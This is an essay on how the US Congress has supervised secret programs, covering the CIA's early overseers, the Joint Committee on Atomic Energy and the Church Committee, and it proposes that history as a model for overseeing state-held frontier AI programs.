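# Legislative intelligence oversight as a model for supervising classified AI programs

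## How a legislature supervises programs it cannot discuss in public

In legislative intelligence oversight, elected legislators supervise their government's secret agencies. In the United States, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1977, do most of this work. Their members, helped by a small staff, read classified reports, question officials behind closed doors and vote on budgets whose details the public never sees. Under this delegated oversight, a few people with security clearances supervise secret activity on behalf of voters and most other members of Congress, who may not see it and have to trust the committees to supervise it well.

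This form of oversight was developed for spying, and legal scholars now look to it for artificial intelligence as well. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks suggests that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a statute modeled on the one for covert action, which is government activity intended to influence events abroad while hiding the US role. How much this model could help with AI depends on how well it works for intelligence programs.

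### What secrecy takes away

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Zegart compares intelligence with farm policy to show what intelligence lacks. Congress always has members who understand farm subsidies, because farmers cluster in certain states and their organizations give legislators free information and reward the ones who use it. The people who care about intelligence are scattered across the country, and few interest groups work on it. Of 25,189 groups in a 2008 directory, about 4 percent dealt with foreign policy of any kind. A member who spends a year overseeing a spy satellite program also cannot tell voters at home about it.

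The other usual checks also depend on information. Reporters can cover a secret program only if someone leaks, which is generally a crime. Legislators cannot hold an open hearing on it. Courts can hear only the cases that others bring, as Deeks (2020) points out in *Secrecy Surrogates*, and people whom the government has wiretapped rarely know it, so they rarely have reason to sue. When a case does reach court, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence on national security grounds, and judges tend to defer.

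Deeks describes four ways in which officials can misuse secrecy. They can conceal bad policies, incompetent work or violations of law, and they can avoid having to defend a decision publicly. Secrecy can also do damage when officials act in good faith, because when few people know of a plan, few ask for the reasons behind it, and errors that an outsider would have spotted go uncorrected. Presidential rules on classification forbid officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and Deeks takes the ban as a sign that officials had done so.

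Deeks accepts that some programs have to stay secret. If the whole electorate could debate an operation, the target could often avoid it.

### Sending a few people to look

In the 1970s, Congress and the executive settled on giving a small number of outsiders access to secret programs. Deeks calls these outsiders surrogates for the public and describes the public's confidence in them as "transitive trust", meaning that people who cannot inspect the agencies trust somebody who can. In *Whose Secrets?*, Chafetz (2013) makes a democratic case for giving Congress this role, because voters choose its members and the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause lets members speak without fear of punishment by the executive or the courts.

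The arrangement has three main parts:

- The intelligence committees do the routine work. By law the executive must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they write the annual bills that authorize those activities. Ten other committees share some of the jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019).
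- Leadership briefings cover what the President considers too sensitive even for the committees. In such cases the President may confine notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight: the four party leaders of the House and Senate and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, reviews government surveillance requests in secret, usually hearing only the government.

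All three depend on what the agencies tell them. Their main independent source inside an agency is its inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency and reports to both its head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of the CIA's inspector general, who must keep the intelligence committees informed of significant problems at the agency and progress in fixing them.

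Members of Congress have reasons to take oversight seriously. They swear an oath to the Constitution, they may belong to the party opposed to the President, and a scandal during their tenure embarrasses them. But Deeks lists reasons they may be lenient. Voters give little credit for secret work. Some members come to identify with the agencies or fear losing future briefings if they ask hard questions, and some would rather not know about a program that may go wrong.

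### Classification, clearance and compartments

*Executive Order 13526*, a 2009 presidential order, classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Top Secret is for information whose disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage" to national security. A separate presidential order, *Access to Classified Information*, requires an employee to have both a clearance, meaning that the government has found the person eligible, and a "need-to-know" for the particular material, whatever its level.

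Officials apply the second condition in advance by creating compartments. Each compartment has a list of people allowed access to one subject or program, and a Top Secret clearance does not put anyone on it. A special access program is a classified program, usually in the Defense Department, with a narrower access list than its classification level alone would require. The intelligence agencies' equivalent is a controlled access program. Zegart reported that about a thousand employees of the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, held Top Secret clearances at the time of writing, but only 73 were cleared for the compartmented information that covers the most sensitive intelligence.

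Access to classified material is also divided within Congress. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense policy publication, some intelligence committee staff may see sensitive National Security Agency material and others may see certain CIA material, so often fewer than ten people can examine any single issue. Members have to read classified documents in a secure room, and few of their personal aides hold any clearance. One committee staffer, speaking to Zegart, estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read.

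Congress has legislated on parts of classification policy, but the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that presidents have more regularly set it by executive order, including the rules on who may classify information and who may see it. The executive branch therefore largely decides which information Congress must ask permission to read when supervising it.

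### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of legislative oversight, which *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, legislators examine some of an agency's activities on their own initiative, reading documents, holding hearings and correcting the problems they find. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up procedures that let outsiders notice problems and complain, then act on the complaints.

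McCubbins and Schwartz thought the second method usually the better bargain. A patrol spends many of its hours on conduct that turns out to be fine, while an alarm directs attention to conduct that has already upset someone, often a voter who will be grateful for the help. A Congress that seems to neglect its agencies may only be waiting for the bell. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, studied the same idea in a setting where the politician knows less than the agency, and can still monitor it by taking cues from the media, interest groups and constituents. (The theory does not cover everything Congress does. Committees also carry out a great deal of oversight that no complaint set off.)

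Intelligence is close to the worst case for fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to alert legislators to problems. Constituents do not know what the programs are doing, interest groups barely exist, and reporters depend on leaks. The remaining warnings come mostly from insiders. Whistleblowers, in Deeks's usage, follow a legal procedure, normally by going to an inspector general who can pass a credible complaint to Congress. Leakers go to journalists and hope to stay anonymous.

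Legal whistleblowing can work. In July 2019 President Trump spoke by phone with Ukraine's president, and White House officials moved the transcript to a highly classified computer system. An intelligence official complained to the inspector general within three weeks, Congress received the complaint in September, and impeachment hearings followed. Deeks treats the episode as a rare success. The whistleblower statutes are hard to use, and they do not stop an agency from revoking a whistleblower's security clearance, which can end an intelligence career.

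Deeks adds some less obvious sources of warning. Technology companies, state governments and foreign allies sometimes learn of secret operations because the executive needs their help, and they can object without publishing anything. Their influence lasts only as long as the executive needs them.

With so few alarms, patrols have to find most of the trouble, and the evidence on patrols is poor. Zegart counted 23 hearings, open and closed, by the House intelligence committee in 2005, against 104 by the House committee on foreign affairs. A review of Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* (2011) in Opinio Juris described the results as discouraging for anyone who sees Congress as the natural home of accountability in intelligence. Hearing counts are a crude measure, as Zegart concedes. They leave out phone calls, staff visits, and the plans officials drop for fear of having to explain them to a committee.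 From outside, that deterrence looks like no oversight. A history of known scandals leaves out deterrence too, but it can also make oversight look more effective than it is, because it omits the abuses that nobody has found.

### What counts as a state-held frontier AI program

A state-held frontier AI program is a government project that trains or exclusively controls some of the most capable AI systems in existence. "State-held" means that the government can run the systems, change them and decide whether anyone else may have them.

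Government use of AI is much broader than this. The Defense Department, for instance, uses computer vision software to pick out threatening activity in thousands of hours of drone footage. When an agency uses a company's model, its purposes may be secret, but some of the people who understand the system work at the company, outside the government, and the company may sell something similar to other customers.

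Testing gives the government even less control. Under an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers voluntarily share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Officials get early access to the models, but developers keep them. The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, commits the government to working with private companies.

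Contracts can make it harder to tell whether a program is state-held. A company could do all the training, and the program would still be state-held if only the government could use or release the result. Such a contract might make the program harder to scrutinize, because the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, does not apply to contractors (Deeks, 2025 book, excerpted by the Miller Center as *Losing public law values*).

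Whether a company or the state controls a model affects who can alert legislators to a problem. A company that supplies a model can refuse a request, go to court or warn Congress. In a state-held program, most of the people who understood the system would hold clearances and depend on the government for their access, and outside firms, such as suppliers of chips or electricity, might not know what the machines were doing.

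### Five questions for judging the overseers

Five questions let us compare oversight of a wiretapping program with oversight of an AI training run: do overseers get access, do they understand what they see, do they find abuse themselves, do they learn of it in time, and can they stop it?

Congress's access to a secret program depends on how many members are briefed, whether they can bring staff, and whether they see documents or only hear a summary. Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 about the limits on Gang of Eight members, and the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* describes wider criticism that leaders who receive such briefings cannot properly consult colleagues or aides. A program's label can also determine which committees oversee it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities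 of the Intelligence Community* (2023), military operations that resemble intelligence work can go to the defense committees instead, and members of Congress have worried that the Pentagon overuses the label "operational preparation of the environment" and so bypasses the intelligence committees. A secret AI project in the Defense Department could raise the same problem.

Giving legislators more information does not ensure that they understand it. Zegart argues that briefings are only as good as the questions members ask. Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–2010 Congress had ever worked in an intelligence agency. Bob Graham, a former Senate intelligence chairman, thought members spent half of their eight-year term on the committee learning the basics (the Senate has since dropped the limit). Technology makes this worse. Deeks finds that Congress has struggled to understand technically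 complex programs even after gaining access to them. Stone, writing on AI for Just Security, says committees usually judge a program by cost, schedule and fixed requirements, which suit a satellite or a building better than software whose goals change as it develops.

Whether overseers find abuse themselves depends on who discovers it first. A committee that opens an inquiry after reading a newspaper may conduct an excellent one, but it learned of the abuse from a leak. A discovery by an inspector general is stronger evidence for the oversight design, because Congress placed that official inside the agency to look for abuse.

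Legislators' options depend on when they learn of a secret operation. The President usually has to report a covert action before it begins, when an objection can still change the plan, but Congress does not typically get advance notice of sensitive military activities that support a larger operation. Legislators who learn of an activity afterwards can assign blame and rewrite the law.

Stopping a program is the hardest part of supervising it. Congress cannot veto a covert action. Its members can object in private, which may make a President reconsider, and they can withhold money. But the intelligence committees only authorize spending, and the appropriations committees provide the funds. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, took the unusual step of objecting on the Senate floor to a classified program that the New York Times identified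 as a spy satellite. The program's cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and the satellite could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. The committee had access and understood the problem, and it had voted twice with bipartisan support to end the program, but the appropriators kept funding it.

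## 1946–1974: Informal oversight of the CIA and a powerful committee for atomic energy

Before the intelligence committees existed, Congress supervised the government's two most secret programs differently. It left the CIA to a few senior members who met rarely and wrote little down. It created a committee for atomic energy with members from both chambers, its own technical staff and stronger legal powers than the intelligence committees would later receive. Both arrangements followed the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Congress had funded that project even though almost none of its members knew what it was for.

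### How Congress paid for the bomb

Patterson (1945) explained in a War Department memo that the Manhattan Project's money came from funds Congress had voted for the Army's Corps of Engineers and for a broad purpose called "Expediting Production". When the project needed more, Patterson and General George Marshall told a House appropriations subcommittee why in closed, off-the-record sessions. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a reporter describes how congressional leaders secretly passed $800 million with only seven or eight lawmakers aware of it. According to Patterson, other members had heard a good deal about the project from constituents, but that did not mean they knew what it was making.

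Senator Harry Truman came close to discovering the Manhattan Project during a routine investigation of war production. He asked about the project's unexplained expenses, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. The secrecy researcher Aftergood (2014) traces several practices of later secret programs to the Manhattan Project, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

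### The CIA's reluctant overseers

Congress never formally decided who should supervise the CIA, which it created in 1947. The Senate Armed Services Committee had handled the founding law and claimed the agency. In the House, a different committee had handled the law but chose not to claim the agency, so oversight passed quietly to the House Armed Services Committee. The two armed services committees shared the job with the two appropriations committees, which controlled the money. Each of the four chairmen picked a few trusted colleagues for an unannounced subcommittee. Snider, in *The Agency and the Hill*, a history that the CIA published in 2008, reports that the Senate Armed Services subcommittee met once in 1951. The subcommittees usually made no transcript, and they had nowhere to store secret papers, so the CIA took back its documents and any notes members had written. Often the only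 record of a meeting was a memo by someone from the agency, so historians rely largely on the CIA's own accounts of these sessions.

In the late 1950s three senators, Richard Russell, Styles Bridges and Harry Byrd, sat on both Senate subcommittees, and the two subcommittees began to meet together. The appropriations subcommittee met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957. In 1958 the Senate's only hearing on the CIA budget was off the record, and according to the agency's own notes, the senators asked nothing about its operations, tactics or finances.

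Some members of Congress did not want to know what the CIA was doing. During a Senate debate in 1956, Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services, said that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that members like himself were reluctant to receive "information which I personally would rather not have". Russell, the committee's chairman, argued that if Congress had to take any agency on faith, it should be the CIA. Walter Pforzheimer, who handled the CIA's relations with Congress, recalled that the main problem was that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen".

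The chairmen were also busy, because they oversaw the whole Defense Department, which was much larger than the CIA. Most had lived through the Second World War, saw the Soviet Union as a mortal threat and thought their job was to protect the agency from the rest of Congress. However, Snider finds almost no sign that the subcommittees leaked secrets in this period.

The failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 is a useful test of whether earlier notice to Congress would have helped. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, described the training and the bases to the House appropriations subcommittee in January. In March he gave the House Armed Services subcommittee a fuller account of the invasion plans, and its members "seemed satisfied", according to a CIA memo. Of the members of Congress who knew in advance, only Senator William Fulbright is on record as objecting,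 and he had heard of the plan from President Kennedy. The subcommittees were briefed early enough to raise doubts, but there is no sign that they did.

Contact later increased. The CIA met its subcommittees 34 times in 1965, and by then each had four or five professional staff. But more meetings did not necessarily mean that members learned more. When Russell let three members of the Foreign Relations Committee sit in on his sessions, all three soon stopped coming because, Fulbright complained, the CIA never revealed anything significant. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had already stopped auditing the agency in 1962 because it lacked meaningful access. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee on the CIA did not meet in 1971, the year Senator Stuart Symington publicly acknowledged that the CIA had been fighting a secret war in Laos for years.

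Its last failure was more serious. In 1973 a new CIA director ordered staff to report anything in the agency's past that might cause a scandal, and the inspector general compiled 693 pages, including the domestic abuses that Congress would investigate in 1975. William Colby, who was about to become director, told two senators and two representatives about the file. Only Representative Lucien Nedzi asked to read it, and he took no further action. The public learned of it from the New York Times in December 1974.

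Nedzi had little to guide him, since no one had settled what an overseer should do with such knowledge. That same month Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, prompted by a leak about CIA operations in Chile. The President now had to make a formal determination, called a finding, that each covert action was necessary, and six committees had to be told of the action.

### Twenty years of rejected proposals

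Members of Congress had been proposing a dedicated committee since 1948, when a representative called for one after the CIA apparently failed to warn of riots in Bogotá. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, the most persistent advocate, first offered a resolution in 1953. He wanted a joint committee with a professional staff, like the one for atomic energy. By early 1956 a third of the Senate had co-sponsored his plan, and the Rules Committee voted 7 to 2 to send it to the floor.

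The CIA worked to defeat Mansfield's proposal, and so helped decide who would oversee the agency. Dulles gave friendly senators arguments to use and urged Russell to call a subcommittee meeting as "a good psychological move". President Eisenhower, who intensely disliked the atomic energy committee, told Republican senators that intelligence was too sensitive for Congress to take up. The powerful chairmen also opposed the proposal, and it lost by 59 votes to 27.

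The idea came up repeatedly after CIA failures, as a CIA review of David Barrett's *The CIA and Congress* notes. John McCone, who succeeded Dulles, privately called it "continued prattle". He knew the model well because he had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which the joint committee supervised. The CIA objected mainly to the staff. Snider writes that under the existing system, the agency briefed congressional staff, but they did not probe.

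### How the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worked

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body, in charge of the nuclear program. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. The state had exclusive control of a new technology, much as it would with a state-held frontier AI program, and most of the work was secret. This is the closest precedent for legislative supervision of such a program.

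The Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress hardly debated. In a 1961 study, the scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal suggest that the drafters may have had a wartime precedent in mind. During the war, the chairmen of four committees had together approved the bomb's hidden budget. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* draws on this study and was written after a 2004 proposal to model an intelligence committee on the Joint Committee.

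Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. Leaders usually appointed senior members, including some from the armed services and foreign affairs committees. Members could stay indefinitely and did not have to give up other assignments to join, so few left and most had years to learn the subject.

The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" of its activities. This duty legally bound the executive because it was in a statute rather than a congressional resolution. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to supply atomic information on request.

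The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had about 20 staff to help members use the information they received, when most standing committees could have only four professionals and six clerks. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974), members and staff often visited laboratories, and staff checked the Atomic Energy Commission's reports directly. The committee kept its secret files in vaults, and an armed guard protected its offices. Unlike the CIA subcommittees, it did not have to return its papers.

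Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to the joint committee. The committee sent identical versions to the House and Senate, and if the chambers still disagreed, its members usually negotiated the compromise. From 1954 the commission needed the committee's authorizing bills for new construction, and from 1963 for its entire budget. Up to three senators from the joint committee also sat with the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered atomic spending, but House appropriators refused a similar arrangement. The Senate arrangement partly closed the gap between authorizing and funding that later allowed an unwanted spy satellite to keep its funding.

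Finally, the committee could hold up some executive decisions. Beginning in 1951, the law required officials to submit certain proposals and wait while Congress was in session, giving the committee time to object. The wait was 30 days for civilian nuclear agreements with other countries, 45 for some commercial pricing decisions, and 60 for military agreements with allies. Congress could block the military agreements during that time by a resolution that the President could not veto. The committee often got its way just because officials knew it could cause trouble. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that resolutions of this kind, known as legislative vetoes, were unconstitutional, so a similar committee today would lack one of the original's strongest powers.

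### The strongest committee Congress has had

Green and Rosenthal called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation", and there is good evidence for this. The committee asked for information while decisions were still pending, so it could influence them. When its members agreed, Congress almost always followed, even when the administration objected.

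The committee also fought for access to information. In the mid-1950s Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, withheld information from it, arguing that he had to be able to advise the President in confidence. Senator Clinton Anderson led the committee's resistance. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and McCone won confirmation as his successor only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the commission.

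Members of the joint committee knew much more than their colleagues. Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971. The arrangement had a drawback, because the joint committee's excellent access depended partly on keeping everyone else out, including senators responsible for the armed forces.

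The committee's power came from its members and political circumstances as well as its statute. It was fairly passive until 1949, then grew assertive under determined members. The executive was often unable or unwilling to push back. Most other legislators neither understood atomic energy nor cared much about it, and they deferred to those who did.

### A watchdog that wanted more reactors

The committee was independent of the President but not neutral about atomic energy, and it used its power mostly to enlarge the program. Its own 1974 account lists projects it "expedited and supported", including the hydrogen bomb, nuclear-powered ships and a new type of reactor. Its members refused to accept the executive's budget ceilings and, from 1957, used authorizing bills to start projects that the administration opposed. Green and Rosenthal thought that, under ordinary committees, the country would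 almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy.

The committee defined its "watchdog" work as making sure that the program made adequate progress and spent public money well. That definition did not include safety, but the committee did not neglect safety entirely. It set up a special subcommittee on radiation in 1957, though it merged this with the subcommittee on research and development in 1961. It did not create a subcommittee on licensing and regulation until 1973.

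Close cooperation also made it hard to tell who was responsible for what. Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, said in 1960 that he saw only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. The influence that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had over the committee shocked Symington. An overseer who has helped make a decision has less reason to look for faults in it. Other members of Congress lacked the information to challenge the result, and they usually had no competing bill either.

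### Why Congress abolished it

The challenge to the committee came from outside and concerned civilian nuclear power. As commercial reactors began producing electricity, safety groups objected that the Atomic Energy Commission was both promoting the industry and regulating it. People could see the plants and argue about them in public, which they could not do with weapons designs. By the early 1970s some of the committee's own members had doubts too, and the unity that gave it much of its influence was weakening. In 1973 the commission's new chair, Dixie Lee Ray, reorganized the commission's staff without the committee's approval, and committee members disagreed about how to respond.

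In 1974 Congress split the commission into a safety regulator and a research agency, and the House gave another committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. Two years later the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Liberal Democrats in the House wanted to slow nuclear development and pay more attention to health, the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons. On August 5, 1977, Congress passed a bill abolishing the joint committee, which became law on September 20 as *Public Law 95-110* (1977).

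The law divided the committee's files and responsibilities among ordinary committees in each chamber, and officials still had to keep those committees "fully and currently informed". Congress used the same phrase when it created the intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, but did not give them the joint committee's control over legislation in both chambers or its power to delay executive decisions. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service asked whether the phrase still had the force it once did.

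## 1975–1976: The Church Committee investigates the intelligence agencies

In 1975 the Senate and the House each set up a temporary committee to investigate the intelligence agencies. The Senate's became known as the Church Committee, after its chairman, Frank Church of Idaho, and the House's as the Pike Committee, after Otis Pike of New York. Burglars, Watergate investigators and newspaper reporters prompted the two inquiries, not the armed services and appropriations subcommittees that were supposed to oversee the CIA.

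### How the abuses came to light

On March 8, 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than a thousand documents. They mailed copies to newspapers and to two members of Congress, Senator George McGovern and Representative Parren Mitchell. Both members returned the papers to the FBI, but The Washington Post published a story about the documents.

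One of the stolen pages contained an unexplained word, COINTELPRO. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, sued for the related records, and in December 1973 he obtained the first documents showing that COINTELPRO was an FBI program to disrupt domestic political groups.

In 1973 the Senate committee investigating Watergate learned by accident that the executive branch had directed intelligence agencies to carry out constitutionally questionable domestic security operations, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. Then, on December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists in violation of its charter. Representative Nedzi had read about much of this the year before in the file of past misdeeds that became known as the "Family Jewels".

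President Ford responded in January 1975 by appointing a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller to look into the CIA's domestic activities. The Senate voted 82 to 4 on January 27 to create its own committee, without waiting for the commission's results.

At a lunch that month, President Ford told New York Times editors that the CIA's past included assassination plots. The editors did not print the remark, but Daniel Schorr of CBS heard about it and reported it on air in February.

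### How the committee worked

The Senate told the committee to find out whether any government agency had engaged in "illegal, improper, or unethical activities" in intelligence work, and gave it subpoena power. The committee had eleven members, six Democrats and five Republicans. Its staff grew to 150, many times the size of the old CIA subcommittees' staffs.

Church and the vice-chairman, John Tower of Texas, preferred to negotiate for documents. They met Ford and his advisers, who promised to cooperate. The agencies were often slow to deliver, but staff eventually got access that the U.S. Senate Historical Office describes as unprecedented. Investigators made particular use of reports that the agencies had written about their own misconduct, including the Family Jewels. They learned from these reports which programs to ask about. Without them, outsiders would have had to request files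 on programs whose names they did not know.

The committee interviewed about 800 people and went through 110,000 documents. *Church Committee Created*, an older page on the Senate's website, lists 250 closed hearings and 21 public ones. The Historical Office lists 126 full committee meetings and 40 subcommittee hearings, although the committee's own report describes those 40 as drafting sessions. Either way, most of the work took place in private. The televised hearings, which began in September 1975, presented a few selected cases, starting with a stock of poisons that the CIA had kept after President Nixon ordered the government to destroy such weapons.

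Ford had promised to cooperate with the committee, but in October 1975 he asked it not to release its report on assassinations. The committee took the report to a secret session of the full Senate on November 20. The Senate did not vote on it, and the committee published it the same day. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2025) show that the administration also tried to prevent an open hearing on CIA operations against President Salvador Allende of Chile. The committee held the hearing anyway and published a report in which it doubted that Allende's government had ever posed a threat severe enough to justify covert action.

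The senators made other concessions. They published only one of their six detailed studies of covert action, the one on Chile, and they left the total intelligence budget out of the final report after the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, appealed to them.

Some Democrats thought Church conceded too much to the Republicans. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) credits those concessions with winning support from both parties for all 14 of the committee's reports. But two Republicans, Tower and Barry Goldwater, declined to sign the final report, which came out in April 1976.

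### What the agencies had been doing

The table lists the main domestic programs and the plots against Fidel Castro, with the time between the start of each and its first public exposure.

| Activity | Years | First public exposure | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO (FBI) | 1956–1971 | Burglars, 1971 | 15 |
| Campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. (FBI) | 1963–1968 | Court testimony on wiretaps, 1969; Church Committee on the wider campaign, 1975 | 6 to 12 |
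| Mail opening in New York (CIA) | 1953–1973 | Hersh, 1974 | 21 |
| Operation CHAOS (CIA) | 1967–1974 | Hersh, 1974 | 7 |
| MKULTRA drug experiments (CIA) | 1953–1960s | Rockefeller Commission, 1975 | 22 |
| SHAMROCK (NSA and its predecessors) | 1945–1975 | Church Committee's inquiry, 1975 | 30 |
| MINARET (NSA) | 1967–1973 | Church Committee's inquiry, 1975 | 8 |
| Plots to kill Castro (CIA) | 1960–1965 | Newspaper columnists, 1967 | 7 |

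COINTELPRO began as an FBI effort to break up the American Communist Party. The FBI later extended it to the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist groups and the student left. Agents wrote anonymous letters to wreck marriages, tried to get people fired and stirred up conflict between violent groups. The committee counted 2,370 such actions. A few legislators had known about some of the early work against Communists because J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, had described it off the record to a House appropriations subcommittee. The 1971 burglary of an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, led Hoover to shut the program down seven weeks later, citing security.

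The FBI began wiretapping Martin Luther King Jr.'s home and office in late 1963, with the approval of Attorney General Robert Kennedy. It then planted microphones in King's hotel rooms, and it offered what it heard to reporters and officials. In November 1964 it mailed King a tape with an anonymous letter, which he took as a suggestion that he kill himself. The committee described a campaign, lasting until King's death, to destroy him as a civil rights leader.

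In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that limited when the FBI could investigate political groups. They were internal rules, which a later attorney general could change.

The law that created the CIA denied it any internal security role. The agency nevertheless opened about 215,000 letters passing through New York to and from the Soviet Union, including one that Church had written. It ended the program in February 1973, after the chief postal inspector refused to let it continue without higher-level approval. The FBI had opened at least 130,000 letters in its own programs between 1940 and 1966.

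The CIA began Operation CHAOS because President Johnson suspected that foreign governments were behind the antiwar movement. The agency found no evidence of foreign control and said so several times, but the White House kept asking. By the end of the operation, the CIA had indexed about 300,000 names and opened files on about 7,200 Americans.

In MKULTRA, the CIA tested LSD and other drugs, sometimes on people who did not know they were taking them. Much of what happened can no longer be determined because CIA director Richard Helms had most of the files destroyed in 1973.

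The CIA's inspector general had known about some of this for years. A 1961 review by the office examined the mail program and recommended preparing a cover story in case it was exposed. In 1963 the inspector general objected to drug tests on unwitting people, and the CIA suspended them. The office could find abuse and, in the case of the drug tests, help stop it, but at the time it reported only to the CIA director, so neither finding reached Congress.

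**The National Security Agency.** Under SHAMROCK, the longest-running program, three telegraph companies began in 1945 to give the government copies of telegrams entering, leaving or passing through the United States. By the program's last years, analysts at the NSA, which intercepts communications, were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to read. Under MINARET, other agencies gave the NSA watch lists of Americans' names to look for in the international communications it collected. About 1,650 Americans were on the lists at some time between 1967 and 1973.

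These two cases are the best evidence of what a determined committee can find. Britt Snider, an investigator for the committee who later wrote a history of the CIA and Congress, started with two brief references to the NSA in the CIA's file of misdeeds and followed them to the telegraph companies. The defense secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, while the committee was asking about it. Justice Department lawyers had come across MINARET in 1973 while preparing a criminal case, and the attorney general had stopped the program then, but nobody told the public.

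Even so, the committee did not get all the information. Lauren Harper, who writes on government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, points out that MINARET's targets included members of the committee. Church and the Republican Howard Baker had been on the watch list, and the government kept their names secret until 2013.

The Justice Department considered prosecuting people over the mail opening and the NSA programs but brought no charges. In 1978 Congress passed a law requiring warrants from a new court for surveillance of this kind inside the United States.

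**Assassination plots.** The committee examined plots against five foreign leaders and concluded that American officials had started plots to kill two of them, Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. It found at least eight attempts or plans against Castro, some involving organized crime figures. None of the plots that Americans had started killed its target. (Lumumba's Congolese enemies killed him in 1961.)

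The committee could not establish whether any president had ordered a killing, even though it had the documents and could question most of the surviving participants under oath. Officials had discussed the subject in hints and euphemisms so that presidents could deny knowing about it, and by 1975 the witnesses disagreed about what those hints had meant. Such ambiguity is a serious problem for an overseer because it can hide who was responsible even when records and witnesses are available.

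In 1967, the columnists Drew Pearson and Jack Anderson wrote about a plot against Castro. President Johnson asked the CIA for an explanation, and its inspector general produced a detailed report, which the agency kept to itself. The CIA had also not told the Warren Commission, which investigated President Kennedy's murder, about the plots. The House Oversight Committee's *Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets Releases Report on Status*, published in November 2026, credited the Church Committee with documenting what the CIA and FBI had withheld from that commission.

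Ford banned political assassination by executive order in February 1976. The committee wanted Congress to make it a crime, and Congress never did.

From the mid-1960s the Army kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the program in a 1970 magazine article. A Senate subcommittee held hearings on it the next year, and the Army wound it down. The Internal Revenue Service created files on more than 11,000 people and groups between 1969 and 1973, and opened some tax investigations for political reasons. It disbanded the unit responsible in 1973, during the Watergate investigations.

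### The committee's explanation and its remedies

The committee traced the abuses back to Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and did not blame any single party or administration. It said they happened because the constitutional checks meant to hold officials accountable "have not been applied" to intelligence agencies. Presidents had asked for results without asking about methods, and attorneys general had seldom enquired.

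The committee also criticized Congress, which had never defined what domestic intelligence work should include and had funded the agencies without finding out how they used the money. Some members had known of improper activities and failed to object, and others had encouraged them. Better access alone would not have fixed this, as Nedzi's case had already shown.

The volume on Americans' rights made 96 recommendations. The main ones would have:

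- confined domestic security investigations largely to the FBI, and kept the CIA, the NSA and the military out of them;
- required a judge's warrant for wiretaps and for opening mail;
- forbidden the FBI to disrupt lawful political groups;
- created a permanent oversight committee with access to whatever it needed.

A companion volume on foreign intelligence proposed written legal charters for the agencies and tighter limits on covert action. Tower accepted that the agencies had committed excesses and that Congress should be more involved, but warned against unnecessarily restricting the President's discretion.

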